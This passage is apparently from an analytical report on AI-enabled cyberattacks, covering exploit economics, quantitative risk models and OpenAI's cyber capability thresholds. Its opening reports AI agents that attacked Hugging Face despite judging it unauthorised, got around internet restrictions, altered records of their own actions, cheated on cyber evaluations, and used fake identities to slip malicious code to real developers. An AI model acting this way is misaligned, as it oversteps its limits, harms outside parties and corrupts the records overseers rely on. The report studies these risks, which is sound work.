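Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Others studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

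METR's account is unusually well informed, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning. They had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to review them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

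### An intrusion with no criminal

Cyber Daily reports that before Hugging Face knew the source, it thought the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". That forecast was about people using agents to attack others, but in this case nobody had decided to attack anyone.

Both the acceleration view and the new-capability view are usually about what AI adds for a person who wants to attack. No such person was behind the attempt at Hugging Face, which wouldn't have happened without the AI system, so "uplift" doesn't describe what the system added.

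The incident supports the new-capability view in one respect, because agents carried out a complex intrusion that no person directed. But many of the measures both sides discuss would not have helped. There was no criminal group for police to arrest, and closing accounts would have been pointless because OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test meant to measure this kind of danger. The failures were in how OpenAI trained, isolated and monitored its models.

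A second case makes this harder to treat as one company's accident. During an AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers and tried to get malicious code into one developer's project, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of its attempts.

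After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether Astra would behave better. It gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

AISI's results were less reassuring. It placed Astra in 499 simulations of a difficult cyber test in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by mistake. In 60 of them (12 per cent), Astra attacked targets outside the test, for example by inventing identities to win the trust of software developers and slip malicious code into their projects. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 simulations.

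The simulations tested whether Astra would stray from its task, not whether its attacks would work, because other AI models played the part of the outside world. The 60 cases were therefore not successful attacks. Astra also often considered that the situation might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. The drop from 60 to 2 suggests that clear instructions help a great deal, but the ExploitGym agents were denied internet access by design and found a way around that restriction.

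### What this means for defended organisations

Agents got past the defences of a real company, Hugging Face, without human direction, which is stronger evidence than any score on a cyber range. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what they can do as a group.

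But few attackers could repeat the attack soon, because it took hundreds of agents, a lot of computing power and an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face is also an unusual target. It processes files that strangers upload, so an intruder has more places to look for flaws than at most companies. And a success rate can't be calculated from one break-in, so nobody knows how many well-defended companies the same agents would have failed to enter.

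Defenders can stop even a large group of agents if they notice the activity and understand it, but having a security team doesn't guarantee either. Hugging Face shut the agents out in two days, before anyone had told it where they came from. OpenAI had much more information about the agents, yet almost eight weeks passed between its first sighting of the message board and the alert that exposed the attack. The agents had been conspicuous, since their activity had knocked one of OpenAI's internal services offline on 4 July.

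AISI is building ranges with active defences, including monitoring and staff who respond during the attack. Results from these ranges would help show how often agents can finish an intrusion when defenders are trying to stop them.

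## Would more exploits lead to more attacks?

A model that writes exploits cheaply will increase crime only if a shortage of exploits was holding criminals back. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argues that for most of them it wasn't. Saxe was answering people who expected attacks to multiply as fast as Mythos Preview and its successors could find flaws. The argument runs roughly as follows:

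1. Attackers want money, secrets or some other result, and they use the easiest method that gets it.
2. Most of them already get what they want with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws.
3. So a shortage of new exploits isn't what limits most attackers.
4. Cheaper exploits will therefore not, by themselves, cause a sudden jump in attacks.

Saxe accepts that attackers' use of AI is growing and that new exploits could let some attackers do more. On this view, the useful question is which attackers those would be.

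### The comparison with chatbots and deepfakes

Saxe argues that new capabilities don't automatically produce attacks. Chatbots that pass for people, voice cloning and deepfakes are already cheap and easy to use. They have brought some increase in scams, phone fraud and misinformation, but much less than alarmed commentators predicted. Saxe expects exploits to spread even more slowly, because using a new one against a real target takes more skill and equipment than adding AI to a phishing business.

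One reader replied that fraud did surge, citing losses reported to the FBI, which rose about fivefold from 2020 to 2025. But those losses grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT's release than after it.

Phone calls are a better counterexample. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, began 11 per cent of them and was the second most common way in, while email phishing fell to 6 per cent. Phone-based deception surged, but Kutscher does not say how many callers used AI, and a fluent speaker can fool a help desk without a cloned voice.

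The comparison also has a weakness that Saxe doesn't address. Chatbots could write messages for criminals, who already had plenty of people to do that. If good exploits were scarce, a fall in their price could matter more.

### How intrusions begin

Saxe's list of easy methods fits the data fairly well. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from roughly the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 per cent of them, by phishing in 16 per cent and with stolen credentials in 13 per cent. Mandiant's figure for exploits was 32 per cent. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, traced 43.9 per cent of the incidents the company handled to valid accounts without multifactor authentication. The ranking of methods is uncertain because security companies have different clients.

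Exploits led Verizon's list for the first time in 19 years of reports. This is little evidence against Saxe, because exploiting known flaws is one of the easy methods. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the boom in AI bug-hunting, and attributes the result to slow updating. The organisations in the sample fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

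Attackers were also using AI mainly for familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of Verizon's observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques rare in existing malware. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon itself warned this picture may already be out of date.

The premise that attackers choose the easiest method also weakens Saxe's argument. If AI makes exploits easier to get than passwords, attackers will switch to exploits. The total number of attacks would grow if exploits reached more victims for the same effort, though switching alone would not increase it.

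### More flaws, but few more exploited ones

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) provides the best evidence for Saxe's conclusion. Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, tracks both published flaws and those that attackers exploit. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose 45 per cent from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10 per cent. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

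There already seems to be more exploit code than attackers use. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 21,667 newly disclosed flaws in the same six months, and 19 per cent of them, about 4,100, had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint saw attackers using 239 flaws. Some of the unused exploits are probably unreliable or work only on obscure software, so there could still be a shortage of the exploits attackers most want, which are dependable and work on products that many valuable targets expose to the internet.

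Garrity's 1.3 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks. The people credited with those 1,061 flaws reported them, usually so that the software's maker could issue a fix. Criminals who find flaws with AI don't seek credit, so the sample leaves out their discoveries. The figure may also rise, because evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

Other companies saw a larger effect. Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) reports that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by up to 40 per cent in a year. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. But Rapid7 also found that disclosures of serious flaws had doubled, so exploitation grew much more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck's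 data show the same pattern, which Saxe's argument predicts.

However, counting exploited flaws can hide a growth in attacks, because one exploit can be used against many victims. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, gives new details of the August campaign against PaperCut's print software. One operator's agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for the two flaws, and fetched a list of targets. They broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total they broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries, but the campaign adds only two to a count of exploited flaws.

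The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they also did much of the work of putting the exploits to use. This counts against Saxe's claim that such work takes a lot of skill and equipment. The case does not show that a shortage of zero-days was holding the operator back, because both flaws were already public.

### From fix to attack

Companies measure the time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation differently, but all find that it is falling. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 measured the time from publication until the US government listed the flaw as exploited, and its median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year.

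Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, by Mandiant's average, attackers exploited a flaw seven days before its fix in 2025, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull the average below zero, so this doesn't mean that most exploited flaws come under attack before a fix exists. VulnCheck found that attacks on 23 per cent of exploited flaws began on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025.

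AI may also undermine open-source projects' practice of discussing flaws privately until a fix is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw with only a rough idea of what it was about. Ezra and Zhang report that when details of two PHP flaws leaked in October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix.

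Faster exploitation proportionally increases exposure most for organisations that update quickly. Suppose attackers used to need four days after a fix was released to exploit a flaw, and now need one. An organisation that updates on the fifth day used to be exposed for one day and is now exposed for four. One that takes Verizon's median of 43 days goes from 39 days of exposure to only 42. The number of flaws attackers exploit and the number of targets they try matter more to slow organisations than this change in speed.

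### Who would do more with cheap exploits?

Novices have trouble knowing what to do once they are inside a network, and then getting paid. Free exploits solve neither problem, but agents that run the later stages of an attack might help with the first. Guru and colleagues gave a risk score to each of the 832 banned accounts in their study, and the share that scored medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Some low-skilled users had moved from preparing attacks to live operations. Anthropic devised the score. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move through a victim's network.

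The hard parts of fraud are persuading victims and laundering the proceeds. A new browser exploit adds little to romance scams or business email compromise, so Saxe's argument is strongest for fraud.

Ransomware gangs can already buy the network access they need. An earlier intrusion provided the way in for 30 per cent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, twice the share in 2024. When one group passed access to another, the median handover took 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Gangs may be limited more by how many victims pay, and how much, than by access. Verizon found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims refused to pay, and that the median payment had fallen to $139,875. Cheap exploits would lower the price of access and could let gangs into better-defended companies with more money. Gangs will use new exploits when they can get them, as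 at least one did in 2025 when it deployed ransomware through newly discovered flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software.

Spy agencies are the clearest exception to Saxe's argument. A criminal who can't break into one company can try another, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences. Mandiant found espionage groups using zero-days against routers and similar equipment, which can't run ordinary security software, and staying hidden for a median of 122 days. Every use of a zero-day risks revealing it, so agencies have a reason to save their best ones for important targets. If AI could supply replacements cheaply, they would have less reason to hold back. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that a Chinese group has already tricked a model into helping it research flaws in firmware,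 the built-in software of devices such as routers. Even with more exploits, agencies would still need people or AI systems to analyse what they stole.

The effect of more exploits would vary most among saboteurs. States that could damage another country's power or water supply have to consider retaliation, and cheap exploits don't change that unless they also make the attacker harder to identify. Lohn describes terrorists as sometimes well funded but historically poor in technical skill, so exploits would remove one obstacle for them. But to wreck industrial equipment, they would usually also need to know how it works.

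### One seller and many buyers

Even if the typical criminal never uses AI to look for flaws, one capable seller could find them for hundreds of criminals. Koch calls this "capability packaging". The seller uses a strong model to find flaws and build exploits, adds a list of targets and an agent to run the attack, and rents out the result, much as Tycoon 2FA rented out phishing. Koch expects criminal services to offer packaged agents by about 2028.

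If this happened, both views would be partly right, because the seller would have a new capability and the buyers would commit more of the same crimes as before.

Zero-days have been hard to sell widely. The more customers use one, the sooner somebody notices and the software's maker fixes it, so an owner may do better selling to a single discreet buyer. But a seller who can replace an exploit within days has less reason to limit sales. Exploits for N-days don't depend on secrecy, and a system like exploit_agent, which automatically turned software updates into exploits, could keep supplying sellers with new ones.

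An expert's exploit can cause widespread damage once it leaks. In 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. It became the basis of WannaCry, a self-spreading program attributed to North Korea. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack.

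Nobody has yet documented a criminal service that sells a steady supply of AI-found exploits. The best sign of such a service would be several unrelated groups using identical code for a new flaw within days of each other. Similar timing alone is not enough. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaws before the fix and three more afterwards, but they could have worked from public information. Other signs would be falling prices for exploits and stolen access, and gangs switching from stolen passwords to new flaws to break in. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit would probably also rise, but by VulnCheck's count it has fallen from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent.

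In May, Google caught criminals with a zero-day that was probably built with AI. They planned to use it widely as partners, without one selling it to the others. The PaperCut campaign suggests that a capable operator may not need customers either. Someone whose agents can attack 395 organisations in one campaign might prefer to keep the profits. Each group would then have more victims, but there would not necessarily be more groups.

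### Why slow organisations may suffer most

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly. Such organizations are common. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

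Murphy and Stone, like Ptacek, think a shortage of skilled attackers has protected most of these organisations. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 per cent chance of earning $10,000, so it is worth $500 on average. If it takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. If an agent can do it for $100, the firm becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. The figures are invented, but the reasoning requires no new exploits, so attacks could multiply even if Saxe is right about exploits.

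Small firms are less safe today than this suggests. They make up about 96 per cent of ransomware victims of known size, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. About 99 per cent of businesses in the European Union are small or medium-sized, so the figure doesn't show that attackers single them out, but it does show that being small gives little protection. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon as saying that many of these attacks are opportunistic and hit whoever has a leaked password or an outdated device.

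Large companies can be slow too. In March 2017 the US government warned the credit agency Equifax about a serious flaw in software it used. Staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

The main counter-argument is that defenders can use the same AI tools. Murphy and Stone agree that AI can check code before release, write fixes, spot intruders and keep a list of every system a company runs. Such a list would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. They expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, because a program has a limited number of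 flaws.

This may not help everyone. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Its maker and an attacker search separately and each find the same share, and the maker publishes a fix for every flaw it finds. A customer who updates at once is exposed only to flaws that the attacker found and the maker missed. A customer who never updates is exposed to every flaw that either of them found, if the attacker can turn each published fix into an exploit.

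| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable against a customer who updates at once | Usable against a customer who never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

As both sides' tools improve, the fast customer is worse off for a while and then recovers, but the slow customer keeps getting worse off. Most organisations are between the two. Makers can also do better than the table shows if they get the best models first, as Anthropic arranged with Mythos Preview.

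For slow organisations, how quickly AI can write fixes matters less than whether anyone installs them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, says makers already fix 96.9 per cent of the flaws it reports within its deadline. Firms that rent their software online can benefit without doing anything, because the provider updates it for them. A hospital with old, custom-built systems has to pay someone to do the work, and if a wave of attacks means thousands of organisations need the same specialists, many will have to wait. Even Equifax, which had a security department and an audit listing its weaknesses, had been trying to modernise for two years when the attackers arrived.

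## Where do risk models place the added harm?

The small firm that becomes worth attacking once an agent can do the job for $100 is a very simple risk model. Larger models split the damage from one kind of attack into four numbers and multiply them:

*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 counts as $1.

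The acceleration view is mainly that AI will raise the first two terms, the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. The new-capability view is mainly about the last two, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds. An attacker with a steady supply of zero-days can get into systems that used to keep everyone out, and breaches of those systems often do more harm. Because the terms multiply, modest changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the four by half, expected harm would be about five times as high.

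### A model of nine attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first attempts to estimate all four numbers. It covers nine kinds of attack and grades attackers on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and level 3 is about ten professionals with up to $1 million. Levels 4 and 5 are the hacking units of leading states.

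For each attack, the researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. In one scenario, level-3 ransomware gangs break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software. The researchers assumed ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. To succeed, an attempt must get through nine uncertain steps, including breaking in (60 per cent), running malicious code (50 per cent) and encrypting the files (80 per cent). Multiplying the nine probabilities gives each attempt a 6.4 per cent chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom, so the expected harm is $102 million a year.

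Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. The researchers thought there could be anywhere from one to 40 gangs. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. Such errors matter less for the ratio between harm with AI and harm without it, because they affect both figures, but they matter a great deal for working out which kind of attack will cause the largest added financial loss.

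### From puzzle scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

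They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI agent solved 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The second was a "saturated" level, where a model reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks.

The conversion is crude. The OpenAI agent had found five BountyBench flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. The researchers treated it as able to find the 14 easiest, because the ranks of those 14 add up to a similar total to the ranks of the five it found. Some steps also had no suitable benchmark. For example, the researchers linked ransom negotiation to Cybench, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles.

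Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates for the ransomware scenario above. They answered alone, discussed their reasons, then answered again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst.

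On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in places by a factor of more than ten.

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The last row multiplies them.

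| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.80m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Expected harm per year | $102m | about $260m | about $600m |

Most of the added harm comes from more gangs and a better chance of success. Attempts per gang change little.

Multiplying the most likely values ignores the uncertainty in the estimates, so the study instead drew random values from each expert's range, multiplied them and repeated this 100,000 times. For late-2025 AI, 90 per cent of the results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. That range is far wider than the difference AI makes in the table.

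### Why phishing rose most and espionage fell

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attack | Attacker level | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect a company's payments | 1 | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | 2 | Rise |
| Phishing to steal and sell network access | 2 | Rise |
| Denial of service | 3 | Rise |
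| Ransomware against smaller firms | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | 4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of a major power company | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | 5 | Fall |

The simulated experts explained the phishing result by noting that models could already write personalized emails and collect information about the recipients. Phishing also needed the least from AI. For the attack on a major power company, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 models could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model at the saturated level probably could.

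Phishing ranks first, but that result is uncertain because neither benchmark measures persuasion. The scenario involves business email compromise, which has not surged in the FBI's figures, though amateurs may commit little of it. Beginners on criminal forums also gained little from chatbots.

Murray and colleagues attribute the falls in the advanced scenarios to the simulated experts' prediction that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them. This is plausible for a single operation, but a state's best hackers would presumably stop using a tool that made them less effective.

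The other reason is that the baseline estimates often allowed for rare, very large values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges. As an invented example, suppose a ransom is usually $1 million but is $20 million one time in ten, so the average is $2.9 million. If an expert predicts that AI will raise the typical ransom to $1.5 million but leaves out the rare large one, the estimated average falls to $1.5 million, about half the baseline, even though the expert expects ransoms to rise. The falls are therefore poor evidence against the new-capability view.

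Expected harm was higher at the saturated level than with late-2025 AI. No single term explained the increases across all nine scenarios, and the study found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. In the data-theft scenario, late-2025 AI increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of the change in any scenario. The simulated experts thought that attacking more often would attract the police and require more infrastructure. If they are right, the simplest version of the acceleration view, in which the same criminals just attack more often, does not account for most of the added harm.

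### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

The two views can predict the same added harm from very different events. In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success causes $50,000 in losses, for a total of $5 million. If AI triples the number of attempts, annual losses rise by $10 million to $15 million.

Now suppose that AI instead makes possible a $100 billion disaster, ten times as costly as NotPetya and close to what OpenAI's safety framework calls severe harm. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 10,000 each year, it also adds $10 million a year. Whether it matters more or less than the extra small attacks depends entirely on that chance:

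| Yearly chance of the disaster | Added expected harm per year | Chance of seeing none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 82% |

Twenty years without a disaster would be unsurprising in every row, so researchers can't use the historical record to tell which row is right, even though the added harm differs by a factor of 1,000. A longer record would not help much, because past attackers did not have the new capability. Researchers can check the estimate for small attacks within a year or two by counting those attacks.

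Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles rare disasters badly. They asked for typical values and ranges, which people find hard to estimate for extreme events. They also favoured attacks that had been common in the past. An attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, so its estimated risk stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Their example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The study is therefore better at estimating growth in existing crime than at testing the new-capability view.

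A second model, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, considers a rare disaster in which a self-spreading program destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. According to GovAI, the main obstacle to building such a worm is the need for an "elite exploit", which lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of each machine, and works on widely used software.

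In 2025 GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

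These figures come from a pilot survey and depend on a condition that attackers may not have met. They also don't show that worms are a bigger problem than ordinary crime. GovAI puts the added damage in the billions of dollars a year, and a 10 per cent rise in the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which were mostly American, would add about $2 billion.

### What the models of 2026 change

The study's estimates form a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that researchers can revise one at a time as evidence arrives. Several of the study's inputs now need revising. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks, to decide how much cyber risk is too much.

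The late-2025 level is out of date. Since Mythos Preview, the saturated level probably describes the best models better. That makes the sabotage scenarios more relevant. The simulated experts had considered a lack of sophisticated exploits the limiting factor in those scenarios, but Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra can build such exploits. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit meets part of GovAI's definition of an elite exploit, though FreeBSD runs on far fewer machines than Windows.

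The estimate of attempts also looks too low. The researchers thought each ransomware attempt took one person about five days, because attackers had to move through the network and find the backups by hand. Even at the saturated level, the simulated experts' most likely figure was 250 attempts per gang per year. The operator behind the PaperCut campaign in August broke into 395 organisations in that campaign alone. Breaking in is only the first step of a ransomware attack, and this is one operator. But the campaign suggests that agents can remove the labour limit that kept the estimate low, which favours the acceleration view.

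Limited access to the best models has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use the AI in question without restrictions. They left out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them at the time, but they suggest adding a fifth term for the chance that an attacker obtains the model's full abilities. That term matters more now because Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos Preview. The chance may not stay low for long, since downloadable models have been only months behind the leading closed ones.

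SaferAI's follow-up post still models no real AI capabilities more recent than those of late 2025. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that benchmark scores are little help in predicting Mythos Preview's impact. The researchers replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their work, and that they were adding results from simulated networks and records of real incidents.

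The same commenter objected that the four terms affect one another. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attack, and if losses become very high, defenders will spend more. The study treats the terms as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. The commenter would prefer to ask experts directly how much damage a model will do, so that their estimates can include these effects.

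The researchers accepted that these effects were missing, but said that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that separate estimates show where people disagree. They have not yet compared the two approaches or checked their model against real attacks. They could start by checking the number of ransomware gangs and their success rate, because a few years of incident data could show whether those estimates are wrong.

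## How do AI developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability?

A developer has to decide before releasing a new model whether it needs stronger safeguards, so it can't wait for years of crime data to check a risk estimate. Many leading developers have set out in advance how they will decide. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published such a policy.

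Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can get from the hospital's booking server to its patient records without human help, the company will not release the model until the company can stop criminals from using it that way.

Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the industry's own association, compares other rules that developers could have used. The computing power used in training is easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A limit on the risk itself, such as a maximum expected loss per year, would be the most direct rule, but it needs estimates as uncertain as SaferAI's. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. To write one, a developer has to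 decide beforehand which abilities lead to serious harm, and the acceleration and new-capability views differ on which abilities those are.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, explains how the company chose its risks as well as its thresholds. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
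- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level that OpenAI defines as severe.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention. The threshold is very high for cyberattacks, since even $200 billion would be 20 times the damage caused by the NotPetya attack, which was $10 billion.

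OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks cyber capability, but OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria for tracking. The trial version (OpenAI, 2023) had included persuasion, and its medium level covered models that could help typical scammers and writers of targeted phishing emails. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Much of the fraud in the FBI's figures therefore falls outside the framework, however much AI speeds it up.

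### High and Critical

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. It could do this by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. OpenAI is concerned that attackers would launch many more attacks of existing kinds and upset the balance between attack and defence.

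A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that, at this level, a single actor could cause a catastrophe, perhaps by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

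The levels also have general definitions that apply to every risk OpenAI tracks. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones bring a risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, describes the difference as one between amplifying existing pathways to harm and introducing unprecedented ones. OpenAI's scale therefore covers both sides of the dispute, with acceleration at High and new capability at Critical.

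OpenAI must secure a High model against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

The High and Critical levels correspond only loosely to the two views. Carlini and colleagues worry most about AI finding and exploiting flaws in bulk. That ability can count as High, and it becomes Critical when it works on many hardened and critical systems without human help. A model could reach Critical through zero-days without using a new technique, by finding familiar kinds of mistake in enough important software.

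The order of the levels is also open to question, because it ranks capabilities by novelty rather than expected harm. A large rise in ordinary attacks could cause more expected harm each year than a small chance of an unprecedented attack. OpenAI argues that novel attacks are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

OpenAI's High threshold may cover more than hacking skill, because the word "including" before its two routes suggests that they are examples. Hughes and colleagues argued that administration and cashing out limit cybercrime more than coding does. If they are right, a model that automated money laundering would also remove a bottleneck. However, OpenAI's published cyber tests are about hacking.

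### Why faster crime can be "net new"

An outcome counts as net new if it could not have been achieved at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost with the tools of about 2021. An attack that uses only old techniques can therefore have a net new outcome. The table applies the test to versions of the hospital attack and assumes that each successful attack costs the victim $0.8 million, the figure in SaferAI's model for ransomware against smaller firms.

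| Outcome | Net new? | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice attacks one hospital with rented tools | No: a novice could rent such tools in 2021 | No: $0.8 million |
| A novice's AI agent attacks 300 hospitals in a night | Yes: out of reach for that attacker and at that scale | Not by cost: $240 million |
| AI agents attack 250,000 organisations | Yes: out of reach at that scale | Yes: $200 billion |

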